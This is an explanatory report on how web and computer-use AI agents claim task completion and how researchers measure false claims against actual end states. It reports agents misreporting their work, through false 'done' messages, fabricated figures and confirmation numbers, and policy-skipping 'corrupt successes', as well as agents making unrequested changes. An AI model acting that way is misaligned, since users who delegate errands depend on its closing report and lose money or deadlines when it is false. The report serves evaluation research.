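# Claimed and verified task completion by web and computer-use AI agents

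## How web and computer-use agents act, stop and report

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser, a desktop or a phone for a user. It reads the screen or the page, issues clicks, keystrokes or commands, and usually ends with a message about the outcome. A web agent is a computer-use agent confined to a browser. People give these agents tasks that should change something, such as booking a table, submitting a form or renaming a file. An agent may report a change that did not take place or fail to report one that did.

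Suppose a user tells an agent to return an item to an online shop. The agent finds the order in the order history, selects the item and a reason, and clicks "Submit". When a success message appears, the agent stops and tells the user that it has filed the return. If the shop's site worked normally, the report is true. But the agent is relying on the success message, and the shop will act on what is in its database.

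### Observing and acting

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of the page or screen and chooses an action, which the surrounding software carries out before returning a new observation. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action a_t based on the user's goal g, any constraints c (such as a spending limit), the current observation o_t, and an internal state h_t, which holds what it retains from earlier steps. They stress that o_t is always partial. Even when the agent has screenshots, page structure and tool output together, relevant facts may be hidden, arrive late or already be out of date, because windows change on their own and permission prompts appear after the agent has formed its plan. In the return errand, the agent never observes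 the shop's database, only pages generated from it.

The model can act only through a harness, the software that gives it the page or screenshot, carries out its actions and ends the run (one attempt at one task, from instruction to stop). *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents two harnesses in unusual detail. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted imitations of familiar sites, including Gmail, Amazon and Booking.

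In the text harness, the model receives the user's instruction, its last action, any error that action caused, and the page's address and structure as text. The structure comes from the accessibility tree, the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers also supply to screen readers. The harness trims the tree to what is visible and usable and gives each interactive element a short identifier. In one shopping task, the tree lists a USB-C cable, its price of $7.99 and an "Add to cart" button with the identifier a25, which the model can press by writing click('a25').

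The other harness gives the model only the instruction and a screenshot of the browser window, and the model responds with coordinates, such as mouse_click(x, y). The harness logs the last action, the error and the address but does not show them to the model, so the model can detect a missed click only by noticing that the next screenshot is unchanged. On the unmodified sites, the pass rates of screenshot-only agents were 21 to 51 percentage points lower than those of text-based agents running the same model. Because the two harnesses are different software, the gap does not isolate the effect of using screenshots instead of text, but it does show how much an agent's success depends on the software around the model.

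Commercial agents have used both channels. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that saw web pages through screenshots and acted through simulated mouse and keyboard input. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes that agent's successor, which combined a visual browser, a text-based browser and a terminal for typed commands.

The agent's memory is also limited. Yin and colleagues' text harness caps the model's input at 26,000 tokens (word fragments). Beyond that, it replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. When the agent writes its closing message after a long run, a line in that summary may be its only record of the page where it clicked the decisive button.

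### How a run ends

A BreakingWeb run ends when the agent issues a command that closes it, when the agent uses up its budget (40 actions, or 600 to 1,200 seconds depending on the model), or when the harness hits an unrecoverable error. The completion action, the command an agent uses to end its own run as finished, is send_msg_to_user('done') in BreakingWeb. The agent can instead close the run with report_infeasible to state that the task is impossible.

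A completion action need not contain a statement of success. The word "done" alone could mean that the agent has filed the return, or only that it has stopped trying. A completion claim is a statement, in words or in a status field, that the task was done, and it is false when the end state contradicts it. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a benchmark for web agents, removes the ambiguity of "done" by requiring a structured answer with a status field, which holds either SUCCESS or an error code such as PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from their own errors, does not require a closing report. It checks whether the agent's last messages state the outcome accurately, and it scores this separately from task success.

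How a run ends is a poor guide to whether the agent completed the task. Yin and colleagues score the final state however the run ended, so an agent that files the return at step 38 and keeps clicking until step 40 passes without having reported anything. Four of their six text-based agents ended 99 to 100% of runs on deliberately modified sites with the completion action, so their use of it gives the user almost no information. The other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, used it in about 65% of such runs, and the screenshot-only agents used it in 38 to 51%.

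### What the screen shows and what the server holds

When the agent clicks "Submit", the browser sends a request to the shop's server. The server should record the return in its database and reply with a status code, 200 if all went well, and code in the page then displays the success message. That message can appear even if an earlier step failed. Similarly, on a desktop, the document in an editor's window can differ from the file on disk, which doesn't change until the program saves it. The end state is the condition of the website's records, the account or the files after the run, whatever the screen displays.

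BreakingWeb includes a group of modifications, called "fabricated success", in which software on the server intercepts a request before the shop's own code receives it and returns a fake 200 response. Some versions add the word "Saved", which makes the page show a green confirmation banner. The database does not change. One published case closely resembles the return errand. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the imitation Amazon, received the fake response and ended the run at step 5 without checking the order's status. The same agent completed the task on the unmodified site within the same step budget. The benchmark's design rules require that an agent can still detect the true state and work around the obstacle, so the agent could have found the failure by checking.

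The researchers required every modification to match some class of real-world failure, so such failures do occur, but the study doesn't measure how often they happen in real shops. Fabricated success accounts for 504 of the 3,114 modified runs of the six text-based agents, but that share reflects how many such variants the researchers wrote. *WAREX*, another robustness study, makes a similar argument about infrastructure, noting that benchmarks run in containers or on stable networks, whereas live websites suffer faults in the browser, on the server and in the connection. Success rates on three existing benchmarks fell significantly when its experiments introduced such instability.

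### Looking something up and changing something

A difference between what the screen shows and what the server has stored matters more for some tasks than for others. ServiceNow sorts web tasks into three types, RETRIEVE (finding information), MUTATE (changing stored data) and NAVIGATE (bringing the browser to a particular page). A user who asks when a shop's return window closes wants the answer itself, which anyone can compare with the shop's policy page. But if the user asks the agent to make the return, the user wants a record on the shop's server, and the agent's message only reports that record.

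Graders have to check information-seeking tasks and interaction tasks differently. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes how WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, does this. A checker compares the agent's answer with a reference for information-seeking tasks, and inspects the final state of the site or its database for interaction tasks.

Agents can also finish lookup tasks confidently with wrong answers. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* examines searches in which the agent must gather many items from several pages. Training raised the share of runs that reached completion from 50.7% to 96.0%. The answers' F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus items and is 1 for a perfect list, rose only from 0.2489 to 0.4529, as judged by an AI model. A careful reader might find the errors in such an answer, but a report that a return is filed contains nothing to inspect.

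Most errands require the agent both to look something up and to change something. To return a purchase, for example, the agent must first find the right order, and if it picks the wrong one, it returns the wrong item.

### Where the report of a return can go wrong

Between the instruction and the closing message, the return errand offers at least these openings for error:

1. The agent picks the wrong item. Yin and colleagues plant near-duplicates for this purpose, such as a two-pack of the same cable at the same price. Applied to a return, the shop would record a real request for something the user meant to keep.
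2. The click does not register, because an overlay intercepts it or the page ignores it, and the agent takes some other sign on the page for success.
3. The request fails on the way, or the server never processes it, and the page displays success anyway.
4. The server records the return with wrong details, perhaps the wrong quantity or a refund to store credit.
5. "Submit" was not the last step. The shop still needs a drop-off point or a click on an emailed link, and the return sits there as a draft.
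6. The agent files the return correctly but alters something else along the way, such as the default address. BreakingWeb fails such a run, because its scorer checks protected records as well as required ones.
7. The agent claims more than it saw. The page acknowledged a request, and the agent writes that the refund is on its way.
8. The shop rejects the return the next day. The report was accurate when the agent sent it, and the user who relies on it a week later is still mistaken.

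An agent that reopened the order page before reporting would catch many of these. It would miss the later rejection, and it would catch the wrong item only if it compared the page with the user's instruction rather than just with its own earlier choice.

### The products in late 2026

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, became part of ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now says that this product too "is no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work. Work launched on 9 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), which likens it to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for background tasks on a user's computer. ChatGPT Work can operate a browser on a remote machine, a browser inside the desktop app or, through an extension, the user's own Chrome tabs. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI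 Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that OpenAI's separate Atlas browser stopped working on 9 August and that Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome. OpenAI also offers Dots, persistent agents that each have a virtual computer in the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI расширила доступ к Dots* reports that OpenAI has since opened Dots to Plus subscribers and to users in Europe, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. BreakingWeb tested models inside research harnesses, so its figures do not apply directly to any of these products.

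### Why the closing message carries so much weight

People delegate web errands so that they don't have to watch them being done. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes hours of clicking around sites that need a login, checking analytics and sponsor bookings, as tedious but necessary work that takes time from writing. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a cloud browser task can continue after the user has closed the computer or turned off the phone, and that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. For much of such a run, nobody sees the pages where the agent acts, and the closing message may be the only part the user reads.

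According to the same help page, users should check the result before relying on it. To check a return, they have to open the shop's site, sign in and find the order, which is a fair part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

A person doing the errand would often have noticed the problem. On the modifications that mainly require checking after an action, human participants in Yin and colleagues' study passed 85.0% of tasks at the first attempt, while the six text-based agents passed between 19.7% and 40.8%. The comparison is rough because the people attempted a subset of the tasks and were doing the work themselves, not supervising an agent. A user who hands over the errand loses that chance to notice. If the shop never recorded the return, the user finds out when no refund arrives, perhaps after the return window has closed.

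## When a completion claim counts as false, and how the rates are computed

A completion claim is false when the end state contradicts it. To compute the rate of false claims, researchers must decide what counts as a claim and which runs to include in the denominator. Studies make these choices differently, so similar percentages may measure different things.

### Self-aware and oblivious failures

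The distinction between "self-aware" and "oblivious" failures goes back to *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a web agent from the company Emergence AI. In a self-aware failure, the agent says explicitly in its final message that it could not do the task. In an oblivious failure, the agent gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, such as adding the wrong product to the cart, without realising it.

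Five people ran Agent-E on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and the researchers sorted the failures by hand. The agent succeeded on 73.1% of tasks. Failures it recognised ("self-aware") made up 14.1% of all tasks, and failures it didn't recognise ("oblivious") made up 12.8%, so it recognised slightly more than half of its failures. Agent-E ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a model several generations old, so these figures don't describe current agents.

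The observation about where each kind of failure occurs has held up better. Self-aware failures typically followed technical obstacles, such as a button the agent could not operate or a site that blocked automated visitors. Oblivious failures occurred when the agent overlooked a requirement or missed a change, such as Google Flights resetting a date typed in the wrong format. On Booking, 68.2% of tasks ended in oblivious failure and 4.5% in self-aware failure. On Google Flights, the figures were 7.1% and 57.1%.

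*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that call software tools instead of using a browser. When the researchers blocked access with a permission error, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, the agent confidently asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent adds up half the rows of a table and reports total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. How often an agent admits failure therefore depends partly on how visible the failure is, so agents will look more honest on a benchmark full of error messages than on one full of misleading pages.

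Agent-E's two categories don't distinguish a wrong answer to a question from a false report of a change. They also cover only failures, so they exclude cases where an agent completes the task but doesn't say so.

### What researchers accept as a claim

Researchers have measured claims in three forms: the completion action, a status field, and a sentence to the user.

The completion action is the easiest kind of completion claim to record. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 152 tasks across six imitation Russian-language sites and logged each harness's completion signal separately from the outcome. One such signal is the "done" action in browser-use, a software library that lets a model operate a browser. In the OpenManus harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna signalled completion on all 152 tasks and met the conditions of 90. In the OpenHands harness, the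 same model signalled completion on 97 tasks and met the conditions of 95.

An agent may use the completion action only to stop, so it would be odd to conclude that the model is honest in one harness and dishonest in the other. Yin and colleagues define a "belief failure" as a run that ends with the completion action although a required change is missing, and they note that the agent "need not claim success".

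A status field, though it looks more explicit, shows how an agent assessed its work only if the agent sometimes writes something other than "success" in it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, payments and shopping through programming interfaces. At the end of a task, an agent could write "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome. Advani therefore left both designs out of the analysis.

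A completion claim made in a sentence to the user is the closest to what matters in practice and the hardest to classify. Advani studied this form using tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations. A program searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs for two sets of phrases. It treated wording such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set" as a claim, and "I cannot", "unable to process" or "transferring you to a human" as an honest failure. The program labelled 616 runs as false claims and 753 as honest failures. The remaining 361 contained both kinds of wording or neither, and Advani called them ambiguous.

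Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs from the two clear groups. The rules are still crude. "Has been" also occurs in "your flight has been delayed", and the program counts "shall I proceed?" as honest failure, although asking this is not admitting failure. The ambiguous runs affect the result more, since false claims made up 35.6% of failures if none of the ambiguous messages was a claim and 56.5% if all of them were.

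An agent that reports a specific result when it stops can also be wrong about that result. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested agents in simulated houses, where some tasks are to find out whether an object is on or off. If an agent reports that a lamp is off when it is on, a researcher can check that report and find the error, which isn't possible if the agent just stops in front of the lamp without reporting its state.

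A completion action by itself is weak evidence of a claim. It counts as a claim, as does a status field, when the agent's instructions define it as a declaration of success and give the agent another way to stop. A sentence such as "I have submitted your return" counts regardless of the instructions, because the user will read it as a claim.

### The claim-outcome table

Once a study has defined what counts as a completion claim, it can tabulate every run by what the agent reported and what it achieved.

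| How the run ends | End state correct | End state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims completion | True completion | False completion claim |
| The agent says that it failed or could not finish | Unreported success | Honest failure |
| The run ends without a report | Unreported success | Failure without a report |

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *CURA* to fill most of this table for a desktop agent. They ran a system built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. Of 290 successful runs, 267 ended with a completion claim and 23 did not. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent did not say it had failed in any of the failed runs.

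Most of the 23 successes without a claim may be correct refusals rather than completed work that the agent did not report. OSWorld includes impossible tasks, which an agent should refuse, and the system correctly refused 20 of them before starting. The benchmark may have counted these refusals as successes. A study that includes impossible tasks should list correct refusals separately, because "unreported success" is a misleading label for them.

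Agents do sometimes complete a task without reporting it. In WebPageBench, the agents that worked only from screenshots gave no completion signal for between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they solved. Chen and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often this happens. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B brought about the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also gave a correct final report in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. On a shopping site, a user who isn't told that an order succeeded may place it again.

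The bottom row is separate because a run without a report may have ended for reasons outside the agent's control. An agent cut off at its step limit has neither admitted failure nor claimed success. Counting such runs as honest failures makes the agent seem more candid than it was, and leaving them out also changes the percentages.

### Three rates from the same runs

Researchers can divide the number of false claims by three different totals:

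- claim rate among failures = false claims ÷ all failed runs
- false share of claims = false claims ÷ (false claims + true completions)
- false claims per run = false claims ÷ all runs

An invented example shows how far these rates can diverge. Agent A makes 200 runs. It succeeds on 120 and claims all of them as completed. Of its 80 failures, it claims 60 as completed, reports 10 as failures and ends 10 without a report. Agent B also makes 200 runs. It succeeds on 180 and claims all of them as completed, along with 18 of its 20 failures.

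| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True completions | 120 | 180 |
| Failed runs | 80 | 20 |
| False claims | 60 | 18 |
| Claim rate among failures | 60/80 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% |
| False share of claims | 60/180 = 33% | 18/198 = 9% |
| False claims per run | 60/200 = 30% | 18/200 = 9% |

Agent B is worse by the first rate because it reports failure less often when it fails. But its "done" messages are much more reliable, since only one in eleven is false, compared with one in three for Agent A. Agent B rarely fails, so it has few chances to report a failure as a success.

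The relation between the rates is easy to write down. Let f be the share of runs that fail, c the claim rate among failures, and s the share of successes that the agent claims. False claims per run are then f × c, and the false share of claims is

fc / (fc + (1 − f)s).

For Agent B, f is 0.1, c is 0.9 and s is 1, so the false share of its claims is 0.09/0.99, or 9%. Suppose it then gets harder errands and fails half of them, but still claims completion on 90% of its failures and all of its successes. The false share rises to 0.45/0.95, or 47%. A false share measured on one set of tasks therefore shouldn't be applied to another set of different difficulty.

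Kumar and colleagues' data include a case close to the invented one. Their main system claimed completion in 90% of its failures (64 of 71), and 19% of its completion claims were false (64 of 331). They also ran a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same 361 tasks. It solved 32.1% of them, and 55.1% of its completion claims were false. Those two figures imply that it claimed completion in at most about 58% of its failures. The stronger agent therefore claimed completion in a larger share of its failures, but its completion claims were still much more reliable.

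The most useful rate depends on the question. The false share of claims helps a user decide whether to check a "done" message, provided the measured tasks resemble the user's own. The claim rate among failures measures how often an agent claims completion when it fails, which helps a developer trying to improve its reporting. A business that runs a thousand tasks a day needs the rate of false claims per run to estimate how many false claims to expect.

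#### Choices that change the percentage

In Advani's AppWorld analysis, agents falsely claimed completion in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs where they wrote a status, or 75.8%. The same two agent designs produced another 1,042 runs with no status, which Advani describes as having stopped before completing the task. If all of those count as failures, the rate among all failures is 49%. Both rates are defensible.

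Some benchmarks contain only failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) presents models with 100 simulated situations in which a step has already failed, for instance because an attachment is missing or a system has denied permission. Four-fifths of the situations add pressure from the user, such as urgency or a request to conceal the failure. This design helps researchers study how agents report failure, but they can't use it to measure what share of completion claims are false, because no run succeeds and any such claim would be false.

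Emelyanov and colleagues' main measure is the completion-verification gap, the difference between the share of tasks with a completion signal and the share that passed. It can hide errors that cancel out. Fara-1.5-27B, an agent that works from screenshots, signalled completion on 95 of the 152 tasks and passed 95, so its gap is zero. But only 84 tasks are in both groups, because the agent declared 11 failed tasks finished and gave no signal on 11 that it had solved. To separate the two errors, the researchers count the tasks that an agent both declared finished and passed. They subtract that count from all completion signals to get the over-claims, and from all passes to get the under-claims.

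### Hard cases

Whether a task is done often depends on what the user asked for or on the exact words of the agent's message, and the table doesn't account for this.

One task in Yin and colleagues' benchmark is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four earns partial credit but fails the task. If it then reports that the invoices are marked, the claim is false. If it reports that it marked four and could not find the fifth, the run is an honest failure. Kumar and colleagues are similarly strict and treat any score below 0.99 out of 1 as a failure. The rates don't measure how much work is missing, because an agent that did nearly everything and one that did nothing can each add one false claim to the count.

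**The right change and an unwanted one.** Suppose the agent marks all five invoices and also an unrelated message. "All five invoices are marked as read" is true, but the run fails because the benchmark forbids changes to other mail. Yin and colleagues put such runs in a separate category, "overreach". A user who says "mark these five" expects the agent to leave the rest alone, so "the task is done" is false in the sense the user cares about. The separate category makes sense because checking the five invoices would not expose the problem, and an agent needs a different kind of check to avoid it. Some scoring methods would also miss it. WebPageBench, for example, lists events that must occur, and an unrelated extra item in the basket would not by itself break a condition that requires the right one.

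One WebPageBench task asks the agent to buy a train ticket and has seven conditions, the last of which is a successful payment. An agent that puts the correct ticket in the cart and stops meets the first six but fails the task. If it then reports "I've booked your ticket", the claim is false, while "the ticket is in your cart and you still need to pay" is an accurate report of an unfinished task. Another task in the same benchmark asks only for a ticket in the cart, so the same end state counts as a success there, and a claim of completion would be true.

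If the shop had accepted the order when the run ended, the agent's report that it placed the order is true, even if the shop cancels the order the next day. If the shop had already declined the payment when the agent wrote its message, the claim is false, even if the page had not yet shown the decline and the claim was reasonable. A claim counts as false if it contradicts the records, whether the agent made a mistake or meant to mislead. A message that the parcel will arrive on Friday is a prediction, which the records at the end of the run can neither confirm nor contradict.

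The message "It should be done" stops short of claiming completion, though many users will read it as a claim. Advani's program would class it as ambiguous because it matches neither set of phrases. People also find such messages hard to label. In Advani's validation sample, human labels and the program's disagreed on 17 runs, and in 11 of those the human had chosen "ambiguous" because the message mixed assertion with hedging. A study can report its rates both with and without hedged messages counted as claims. The difference may be small for some agents, since in 61 of the 64 false claims in Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent acknowledged no obstacle.

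**Correct end states reached by breaking policy.** A customer-service agent might skip an authorisation step that company policy requires, then issue the refund the customer asked for. Its claim to have issued the refund is still true. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success", a correct final state reached by violating procedure. They reassessed successful runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with six yes-or-no checks. The checks cover whether the agent followed policy, described policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. A success counts in full only if it passes all six.

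Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. Applying the checks lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate on airline tasks from 40% to 9%. GPT-5 made these judgements, but the researchers reviewed by hand all 131 airline successes it had judged corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them.

Advani points out that corrupt successes and false claims never overlap, since corrupt successes occur only in runs that the benchmark passed and false claims only in runs that it failed. This applies only to the claim that the task is done, and other statements in the message can still be false. Some corrupt successes contain invented prices or confirmation numbers. For example, an agent can truthfully tell a customer that it has changed a booking but give a reference number that does not exist, and the claim-outcome table counts that run as a true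 completion.

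## How the actual end state is established

Every rate in the claim-outcome table depends on knowing whether the end state was correct. Researchers who run their own copy of an online shop can check its database, and on a test desktop they can read the files. On a live website, nobody outside the company can see the server, so people judge the end state from screenshots. All of these methods produce errors, which carry over into the measured rate of false claims.

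### Comparing stored records before and after

To check the return errand, a researcher who controls the shop saves its records before the run and writes down how they should look afterwards. If the customer wants to send back one of two items in an order, the specification might be:

| Record | Before the run | After a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Return requests on the order | None | One, for the USB-C cable, quantity 1, refund to the original card |
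| The other item in the order | Delivered | Unchanged |
| The customer's default address | Home | Unchanged |
| All other orders and customers | As loaded | Unchanged |

The top row gives the required change, and the other rows give changes the agent must not make. An agent that files the return and also alters the default address fails on the third row, but it would pass if the checker tested only the top row.

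Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, apply this method to 507 business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Their test environment, Microsoft's ThinkingBox, gives each task a set of initial records, a simulated user who supplies details only when asked, and hidden checks c₁ to cₘ. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

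V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A run fails if any check fails. The agents call software tools instead of using a browser, so the scores don't apply to computer-use agents, but the method works for any website whose database the researchers control.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special_requests field is still empty. The test computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the expected one. A judge model checks only whether the agent told the traveller that the room is subject to availability, because no database field records this.

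Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise, a return left over from one attempt could let the next one pass without doing anything. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six such unearned successes in its own experiments and none in 37 WebArena runs it audited.

Microsoft ran each model 20 times on each task. In the latest results, in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.16% of its attempts and passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20. The same post asks how many failures would have been visible without the database. Twelve models made 121,680 attempts and failed 79,853. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had used a tool that changes records, received no error in its last tool response, and ended with a message that signalled completion. The database showed otherwise. In 77.61%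 of failures a field held the wrong value, in 43.30% the agent had made a change nobody asked for, and in 25.36% a required change was missing. (Some runs had more than one of these faults.)

The 67% differs from the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed completion, because it leaves out agents that did so straight after an error. It also includes messages that may have been true. The quiet-room task also requires the agent to close a support ticket, so an agent that adds the request but leaves the ticket open fails, even though its message to the traveller is accurate. In another task, a model correctly left a booking alone in all 20 attempts but failed one because a tag was missing. Before counting a failed run as a false claim, a researcher needs to check that the agent's message claimed success on the part of the task that failed.

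A record comparison covers only what its author specified, as Microsoft warns, but it can also be too strict. If the shop asks for a reason and the user gave none, "ordered by mistake" and "no longer needed" are both acceptable, but a hash of the whole database will match only if the agent chose the reason in the expected copy.

The timing of a check can also make its result wrong. ThinkingBox reads the records when the conversation ends and then shuts the session down. A real shop might queue the return and write it to the database a minute later, and an immediate check would label a true claim false. The shop might also store the return and then undo it when a later step fails, and an immediate check would pass a change that did not last. A second check after a fixed delay would catch many of these cases.

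### Why the right commands are not enough

Some tests check the agent's commands instead of the records. In an example from Microsoft, a test requires four tool calls in a fixed order, including an unnecessary lookup of the customer's profile. An agent that skips the lookup fails even if it updates the booking correctly.

The opposite error matters more for false claims. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can call the right function with the wrong record. In the return errand, a log of clicks shows that the agent pressed "Submit" but not necessarily which item it had selected. A request with the right contents can also have no effect. In BreakingWeb's fabricated-success variants, for example, the shop's code never receives the request.

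According to *Web$hell* (2026), WebArena-Verified's checker compares the agent's final response and recorded interactions with criteria for each task. On a site that works normally, a record of a valid request and a successful reply is good evidence that the change took place. That record is much weaker evidence on a site where the reply might not reflect what is in the database, and false claims of completion are most likely on such sites.

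Checking some rules still requires command logs. For example, an agent that opens another customer's order breaks a privacy rule without changing any record.

### Scripts that inspect files and settings

On a desktop, the end state is spread over files, application settings and open windows. XLANG's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks, or 361 without the ones that need Google Drive. Each task has a prepared starting state and its own evaluation script, which inspects the machine after the agent stops. The agent may reach the required state by any method, so editing a spreadsheet with a Python program counts the same as clicking through the menus.

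Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed all 361 tasks and found serious errors in about 10%. Some scripts were too strict. In one task, the agent has to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires pickup and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction. Other scripts were too lax. In one of these tasks, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Another task had 24.93 stored as the correct answer, but Epoch calculated 25.27.

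Ambiguous instructions are harder to count. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether this made the task fatally ambiguous. If an agent moves the box and reports success, the script fails the task and the report counts as a false claim, though some users would be satisfied with the result.

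Scripts can also go out of date. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites. One script looks for a hotel search result at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign would cause the script to mark every correct run as a failure. OSWorld's maintainers revised most tasks in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch's review. Two studies that report OSWorld results may therefore have used different checkers.

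The scripts also generally don't check for damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues list both OSWorld and WebArena as lacking checks for side effects. An agent could pass if it exports the right file but deletes another.

These errors matter more as agents improve. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% in August. Fable failed about 50 tasks, and Epoch's count of errors, a tenth of the benchmark, is about 36. The two numbers can't be subtracted because Epoch's count includes lax scripts and predates these scores, but anyone collecting false claims from so few failures should read each run. The newer OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks with about 27 weighted checkpoints each, according to Epoch AI, and its partial score roughly indicates how much of the work was missing.

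### Human raters on live websites

Online-Mind2Web is the best-known attempt to grade agents on sites the researchers don't control. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. The researchers started with 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The final set combines tasks from Mind2Web and a related benchmark with 75 new ones. A person needs at most five steps for 83 of the tasks, six to ten for 143, and eleven or more for 74.

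At least two people judged each run by the six agents, using the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third person settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four, including Agent-E, scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager.

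Much of the difference came from the tasks. A simple program that typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Agent-E's developers used human raters on WebVoyager and reported 73.1%, so lenient automatic scoring can't explain its fall to 28.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Agents in the Online-Mind2Web experiment were also told not to use Google, and Agent-E and two others were limited to 25 steps.

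Automatic scoring also contributed, because WebVoyager's judge model reads the agent's final response along with the screenshots and can record a false claim in it as a success. Xue and colleagues found that these responses often contained invented content, which led the judge to pass failed runs. In one run, the agent Browser Use was looking for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and presented a list of cars "near Kentwood" that included one in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and one in Murrieta, California.

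Their own judge model, WebJudge, never sees the final response. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements stated in the task.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. It decides between success and failure using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched the human verdict in 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. WebVoyager's judge, using the same model, matched the human verdict in 78.7% of runs. OSU NLP, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, still tells developers to leave agents' responses out of automatic evaluation.

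The 2025 success rates are out of date. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists human-evaluated scores of 97.67% for Hark Handoff and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5. WebJudge also no longer seems to match human raters closely. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* lists Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% according to human raters and 57.3% according to WebJudge, and Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and 47.7%. Yutori, which sells a competing agent, reported these figures.

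Human raters of this kind see only what the agent's browser displayed. Most of the published example tasks ask the agent to find or filter something, so the result is on the screen. If the task were to return a purchase and the shop showed a success message without storing the return, the raters would probably be fooled along with the agent. Screenshots can be inadequate even for searches, because they may not show the exact query and filters. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives its judge model the web addresses and network requests. The judge then has more detail about the browser's requests but still can't see the server's records.

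### What audits of the checkers found

WebArena's original checkers have drawn the most criticism. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks that three agents had all failed and found errors in about 134, a fifth of the 684 tasks under study. The error was in the task or its reference answer in 75 cases and in the scoring in 59. A typical scoring error was to require an exact match without telling the agent to return only the answer. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks and noted that some checkers are too lenient because they accept any response that contains the right string.

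*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failure verdicts from five benchmarks and concluded that 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the checker had rejected a successful run, and in the rest the task was broken. For WebArena the share was 21.7%, but that is only five of 23 verdicts. Without screenshots, one of the audit's two AI judges identified eight wrongly rejected runs instead of 14.

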